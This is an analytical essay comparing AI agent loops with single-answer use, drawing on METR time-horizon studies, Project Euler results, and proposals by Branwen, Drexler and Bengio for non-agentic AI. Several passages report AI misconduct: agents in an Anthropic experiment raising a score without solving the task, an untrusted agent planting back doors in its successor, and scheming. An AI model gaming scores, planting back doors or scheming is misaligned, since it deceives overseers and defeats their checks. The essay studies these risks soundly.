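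A fair comparison would allow the same model one reasoned answer to each of METR's tasks, but none of these studies includes that condition. It looks feasible for many of the shorter tasks. A program could put the instructions and files into the prompt, ask for a complete solution, and grade it with METR's usual scorer. For other tasks, their design would make them almost impossible to solve in one answer. In one, the agent can query a function a limited number of times and has to learn from the outputs. A model that answers once would have to choose its solution without seeing any of those outputs.

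The performance loss from removing the loop depends on task length, so the ratio between two such horizons would not measure it. Suppose the invented model's horizon drops from 64 minutes to 16 without its loop, while its curve stays equally steep. Its success rate then falls from 92% to 77% on four-minute tasks, from 50% to 23% on 64-minute tasks, and from 8% to 3% on 17-hour tasks. These losses are 15, 27 and 6 percentage points, or 16%, 54% and 68% of the score with the loop. A researcher would therefore have to report success rates at each task length as well as the horizons.

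#### Horizons on question-answering benchmarks

METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025), offers an indirect clue because it extended the method to question-answering benchmarks. According to Thomas Kwa's later summary, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw the screen poorly.

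Models usually answer a contest mathematics problem in one reply. Using a computer through its screen always involves a loop, because the model has to look at the result of each click. So models reached long horizons on mathematics problems, which don't need a loop, but only very short ones on computer use, which does. This shows that a loop doesn't guarantee a long horizon, though it doesn't show that software tasks can be done without one.

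A time horizon has little meaning in domains where a task that takes a person 20 minutes is no harder for a model than one that takes two. Nguyen and Fithian note, for example, that METR found little connection between how long questions about videos take people and how often AI answers them correctly.

### Project Euler with and without a wrapper

Holmes and Schmitt came closest to the missing comparison when they applied METR's method to Project Euler, a website that records how soon after publication each user solves a problem. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times, since slower solvers may have started late. The AI results came from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics and had run some of them both alone and inside agent wrappers.

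| Model | Horizon alone | Wrapper | Horizon in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 minutes | Euler Agent | 86 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 20 minutes | Euler Agent | 42 minutes |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 minutes | Euler Agent 1 | 104 minutes |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 minutes | Euler Agent 2 | 55 minutes |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 minutes | Euler Agent 3 | 49 minutes |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 minutes | August solver | 22 minutes |

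All six wrappers are associated with longer horizons, by factors of 1.2 to 5.4. But the models "alone" could already run code up to 200 times per attempt before giving a final number, so the table compares a simple agent loop with a more elaborate one.

The wrappers could break a problem into parts, retry, or submit several candidate answers and be told whether each was right. That feedback helps a lot, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can keep looking, when it might otherwise submit the same wrong number with confidence. Such perfectly accurate feedback resembles the hidden tests in ExecCritic.

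The figures are also imprecise. The wrappers ran on at most 24 problems, and the one with the best result ran on only 19. The 90% interval for its 104-minute horizon is 49 minutes to more than 100 hours. Holmes and Schmitt call the comparison an observation about the benchmark and don't claim that the wrappers caused the gains. The four Grok 4 Fast results are perhaps the most useful part, because they show how much the results depend on the particular wrapper.

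Token use also tended to rise more steeply with problem difficulty in wrapped set-ups than in models tested alone. Holmes and Schmitt compared human time with the number of tokens a model wrote per correct answer, leaving out problems it solved less than half the time. When human time doubled, GPT-5.4's tokens per correct answer rose by only about 56%. This number grew faster than human time for none of the 17 models tested alone, but it did for five of the eight wrapped set-ups. These wrappers may have been searching more widely, and part of their gain could come from the extra computation. Some of the five growth estimates are based on very few problems.

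Models improved even without the wrappers. The best horizon on Project Euler without a wrapper rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, doubling about every 75 days.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

METR used its own tasks to test whether commercial coding agents have longer horizons than research scaffolds, as they should if the design of the loop were critical on long tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more elaborate research scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then takes only the best-rated action.

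Neither commercial product came out ahead. METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, a difference that favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising as it approached that limit. But when METR raised the budget to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed in preliminary results.

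The transcripts contain some failures typical of each product. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realized only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On the task with a limited number of queries, it several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. GPT-5 in Codex tended to end by offering further help, though no user was present. METR suggests that these products do no better on its tasks because their designers expect a person to check in regularly.

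So a loop can go badly even when the model has all the right tools. In the four-step run, the model received the information it needed but did not act on it. To repair an error, a model must receive a signal that something is wrong and abandon earlier work if necessary.

METR's horizons have wide margins of error, so METR could easily have missed a product that lengthened them by 20% or 30%. The wrappers for Claude Code and Codex were also a little rough, and METR used the general GPT-5 model instead of the version trained for Codex. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so no one loop seems best for every model.

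### An uneven scale

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a human needs for a task, t, makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in the formula, log₂(t), with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t). All 26 models in their data shared the same f, which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore not much harder for a model than one that takes three minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

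The step-by-step derivation would not predict a flat stretch, because if more human time meant more steps, and each step carried a risk, difficulty should rise throughout. The extra minutes in this range may go into typing and reading, which take a person time but add few risky steps for a model. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation, and the flat stretch may just reflect which tasks METR included.

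*BRIDGE* (2026) found a strong linear relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI on METR's data, with an R² of 0.81. It then used the fitted line to estimate human times for benchmarks without exact timings, including SWE-bench Verified. But a line that fits well over a range from seconds to many hours can still be wrong over part of that range, such as the few minutes to an hour that many SWE-bench fixes would take an engineer.

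The correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the flexible curve is almost the same as METR's original. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons track their own measure of overall ability almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than they track the corrected horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to models' capability, even where its units are misleading.

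For a comparison with and without a loop, though, the units matter. If removing the loop cut a horizon from 30 minutes to three, the model might have lost very little ability. A cut from five hours to 30 minutes would be much more serious. The three-minute horizon for answers without reasoning sits close to the bottom of the flat stretch on METR's tasks, which is another reason not to read too much into the factor of 320. (Its own benchmarks may not have a flat stretch in the same place.)

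#### How precise the numbers are

Individual horizon estimates are rough even without this complication. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa stresses that METR takes those error bars seriously and can't say whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the task suite has few very long tasks, and that their human completion times are more often guessed than those of shorter tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with that suite.

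The measured horizon also depends on which people are timed. On Project Euler, GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours against the fastest solver of each problem, 4.3 hours against the fastest five, and 107 hours against the fastest 50. Much of that increase comes from people who started days after a problem appeared, which METR's timed attempts avoid. However, METR's testers are new to each project, so they usually take longer than an engineer who already knows the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire.

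The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor scales every horizon equally, so it doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, that could distort the doubling time too, and the public data can't rule this out.

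### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR released new measurements to address the shortage of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and METR's original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year. In January, Kwa had put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, or roughly a fourfold increase in a year at the faster end.

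Horizons without written reasoning had only been doubling each year. If both trends continued, the gap between agents and unreasoned answers would grow about fourfold annually. Better use of the loop or better written reasoning could each explain part of that growth, but most of the gains could equally come from training on the kind of work METR measures. We can't tell these causes apart from the two trends alone.

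The November update also added tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

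These results fit the idea that the information a loop returns limits how much the loop helps. An agent that designs an evaluation can revise its design many times, but it gets no feedback on whether a researcher would find the result useful. In the earlier arithmetic, it repairs few of its errors because it can't detect them. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it needs a reward, and it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was right. The models may therefore be weak at such work mainly because they have had little training in it, in which case better feedback during the task would not be enough.

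METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about what that gap means, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

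## Keeping a person or a fixed program in charge of the steps

An agent that works unsupervised for hours can also do damage throughout that time. Some researchers therefore want AI systems that only answer questions and leave every action to people. They hope such systems could help with safety research in particular, where relying on an agent means trusting the kind of system under study. Critics reply that a system that can't act will be much weaker.

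### Branwen's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen makes that reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent AI also acts on the information itself. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools for two reasons.

One reason to remove the person is economic. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part comes to dominate the total time. If a person accounts for half the time in each cycle, even an infinitely fast model can only double the speed. The model's owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the model improves.

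The other reason is that a system which can act can choose what to learn next. Suppose it has to find a cutoff between 1 and 1,000, and each test shows only whether the cutoff lies above or below one number. If it sees each result before choosing the next test, it can halve the range every time and finish in about ten tests. It would need nearly a thousand to be sure if it had to choose them all in advance. Branwen cites similar gains from models that pick their own training examples and from trials that stop early once the results are clear.

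Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The models that did worse in SWE-agent than in a fixed pipeline apparently hadn't learned this.

The best reply to the argument about learning is that it shows the value of seeing results, and a model can see results without acting. DeepSeek-R1 improved a great deal with feedback in KernelBench, although a fixed program decided what to run. A person could likewise report ten results to a model searching for the cutoff. This reply doesn't answer the economic argument, because having a person relay the results still takes time.

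### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a single general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence*. People value AI for particular services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One such service can be developing new services. A collection of services that includes this one could eventually do everything a general agent could, so the practical reasons for building an agent with open-ended goals would be weak.

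Drexler's plan keeps the iteration. In an engineering design example, one component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the discussion into a technical specification. A third repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs.

Drexler also responds to Amdahl's law, arguing that people can direct a process from outside it. They can set its objectives and judge its products (guidance), or watch for trouble and step in (monitoring), and neither has to delay the work. Only a person who carries out steps inside the loop can delay it. Speed matters in financial trading and missile defense, but in slower strategic decisions, a system that could decide well can suggest good options and let a person choose.

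The strongest objection is that dividing a job into services in advance requires knowing which steps it will need. This may partly explain why Agentless, whose program sets the order of steps, fell behind OpenHands in languages other than Python. Drexler counts coordination as another service, but a coordinator that chooses each step based on the last result is running an agent loop.

Drexler's definition of a service excludes open-ended goals but allows loops. A coding agent with one issue to fix, a token budget and a turn limit fits the definition because it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources. Drexler's proposal might therefore not lower SWE-bench scores at all, but it offers less protection to someone who worries about loops themselves. Drexler also acknowledges that there is no clear line between agents and other systems, and that linked services could develop agent-like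 behavior that nobody intended.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. They defend the design by arguing that a system can understand the world without having goals in it, and that dangerous goals come from training a system to imitate people or rewarding it for the effects of its outputs. They also argue that choosing a good experiment is a kind of prediction, so a system can do it without having goals.

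The last premise directly answers Branwen. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment yields zero bits of information when both predict the same outcome. It yields one bit when they predict opposite outcomes, which is enough to settle the matter in a single run. A predictor can calculate how much information an experiment would yield from its own probabilities. People then run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle repeats.

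In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal safety argument for this approach. It requires that training never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, explains that if the system has to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit does that work. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predicted risk of giving it is too far above the risk of staying silent. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous with this guardrail in place.

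The proposal lacks evidence about performance. Its arguments are theoretical, and the 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from mere claims but does not supply a finished algorithm. The guarantee also covers only the predictor, not an agentic system built around it. LawZero is now researching how to extend the guarantee to such systems.

This limit matters for any iterative use. Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent. Someone who pastes a test result into the next prompt is doing this. Safety then depends on what that person checks between queries.

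### What it costs to relay results by hand

A model restricted to single answers can still work iteratively if a person runs its code and pastes the output into a new prompt. If the person runs every command the model writes and returns the full output, the model receives the same text an agent would. It should then score about the same as an agent, though the process takes up the person's time.

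Agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task in the SWE-bench records that Lin and colleagues counted. If each run took a person five minutes to copy over, start and report, that would come to 44 minutes per task. The table does the same calculation for other work, including METR's search for faster GPU kernels, which made up to 300 attempts per problem.

| Work | Results to relay | Human time at five minutes each |
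|---|---|---|
| One issue, GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent | 2.0 | 10 minutes |
| One issue, average of all records | 8.8 | 44 minutes |
| One issue, Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands | 18.7 | 94 minutes |
| One GPU kernel, one attempt at a time | 300 | 25 hours |
| One GPU kernel, eight attempts at a time | 38 batches | 3.2 hours |

Relaying tests by hand would mostly waste time in bug fixing. Claude Code ran about nine tests per issue and resolved two more issues per hundred when it could run code than when it couldn't. Relaying those tests by hand would take 75 hours per hundred issues, or about 37 hours for each additional fix. Even if the true benefit were seven issues per hundred, the top of the margin of error, each additional fix would take almost 11 hours, while an engineer could fix most of these bugs in less than an hour.

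Kernel research gains far more from feedback, but 25 hours of copying and pasting for one kernel is hard to justify. Running attempts in batches of eight takes less of the person's time because they step in less often, assuming that a batch takes no longer to handle than a single run. But the model can't use the result of one attempt when it writes the others in the same batch.

A fixed program can relay results without taking anyone's time, as in KernelBench, and can refuse any command that isn't on a list. That leaves a person with the steps that need judgment, but even there the protection can weaken. Branwen warns that the more people trust a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Someone may spend five minutes copying a script without reading it.

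### When the user keeps adding requirements

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that have to work with a simulated user. It ran 75 long tasks from three existing benchmarks in two ways. In one, the agent got the full instructions at the start. In the other, a language model played a terse senior developer who opened with a vague request, reviewed the agent's work, and added requirements one at a time. Both versions used the same tests to grade the final code.

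| Agent | Full instructions | Gradual instructions | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09, rising to $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78, rising to $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55, rising to $7.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96, rising to $6.10 |

The experiment changed the instructions between versions, so these losses don't measure the effect of having a person relay results. In both versions, the agents could run code in their own workspace. The simulated developer could search and read the files but couldn't run tests, so it had no results to relay. A person who relays results leaves the instructions unchanged and supplies the output that the agent would otherwise have got from its own shell.

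Gradual disclosure may not explain most of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a plainer simulated user, without the developer's persona or the rules about holding requirements back. With this user, both leading agents resolved 29.3% of tasks, only four to seven percentage points more than in matching runs with the demanding developer. A model also labeled the failed attempts from the demanding version. About a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements, another third were for technical bugs, and about 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. Agents could also forget requirements with a human relay, since that produces a long conversation too.

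*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to a person passing on results. A program runs the official tests after each of the agent's replies, and the simulated user's next message depends on the outcome. Across 72 tasks, the best agent after one exchange, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 31.9%, and the best by the eighth, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 81.9%. But the user sometimes guesses the wrong cause and also reveals facts missing from the first message, so the gain combines the effects of test feedback and better instructions.

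### Four kinds of safety work

How much a safety researcher would lose by keeping a model out of the loop depends on the task.

Code review probably loses the least when a person or a fixed program controls the steps. Most of the evidence is in the code itself, so a single answer from the model can be enough if someone supplies the right files, and a person can run one test to confirm a suspected flaw. The small effect of banning execution in bug fixing supports this, although a deliberately hidden back door may be harder to spot than an ordinary bug. Bengio and colleagues consider this work suited to a system without goals of its own, because an untrusted agent helping to design its successor could insert back doors that people can't detect.

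A model can also propose an experiment in one reply. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to read a short alignment proposal and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 then criticizes the plan. The model misses nothing by answering once because a first experiment has no earlier results to build on, though a second experiment should depend on what the first one found.

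A series of training experiments is different, because nobody can tell from a prompt how a new mix of training data will change a model's honesty. As with the scripts in RE-Bench, an agent has to make the change and measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained other models to reduce ten failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The agents' methods reduced the failures on benchmarks chosen in advance, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

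Improving a defense also takes results, some of which come from an opponent. A model can propose a filter for known jailbreaks in a single answer, but improving it requires knowing which attacks get through. If the attacks are a fixed set, a program can run them all and return the failures. But if an attacker is adapting in real time, each five-minute relay of results gives the attacker five more minutes. Drexler expects AI control to win out in similarly fast exchanges.

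### Nine agents on an alignment problem

An experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026 shows where earlier results come into a research project. The problem was how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The measure was the share of the performance gap that training recovers:

(trained student − teacher) / (student's full ability − teacher)

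If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80%, a student that gets to 70% has recovered half the gap. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days refining four known methods on small Qwen models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. According to The Decoder, there were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. They shared a forum and a server that scored their methods.

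People supplied the starting directions, and a single answer could have supplied each agent's first idea and a first draft of its training code. After that, the agents needed scores from the server to tell whether a change was worth keeping, and they used the forum to build on each other's findings. Anthropic calls this process hill climbing, which means repeatedly looking for changes that raise a score.

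A person could conceivably have relayed those scores. If each agent had requested one score an hour (an assumed rate), 800 relays at five minutes each would have taken 67 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have added $6,700 to an $18,000 project. The burden is much smaller than for kernels because each experiment here would take far longer than the relay. But the agents averaged about 18 hours of work a day, so a person working office hours would have left them idle much of the time.

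A person relaying only the scores would also have missed the main problem, which was that the agents sometimes raised the score without solving the task, in some cases by methods Anthropic had not expected. According to The Decoder's headline, the results "vanished in production". Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. People can design those evaluations outside the loop, which is guidance in Drexler's sense.

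Some safety questions have no score that an agent can improve through iteration. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a program in which people and many copies of one AI agent work out how to align the next, more capable one, with people handing over a larger share of the research each generation. The program produces an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (secretly working toward its own goals). An agent could run thousands of experiments to inform that estimate, but no evaluation server could check whether it was right.
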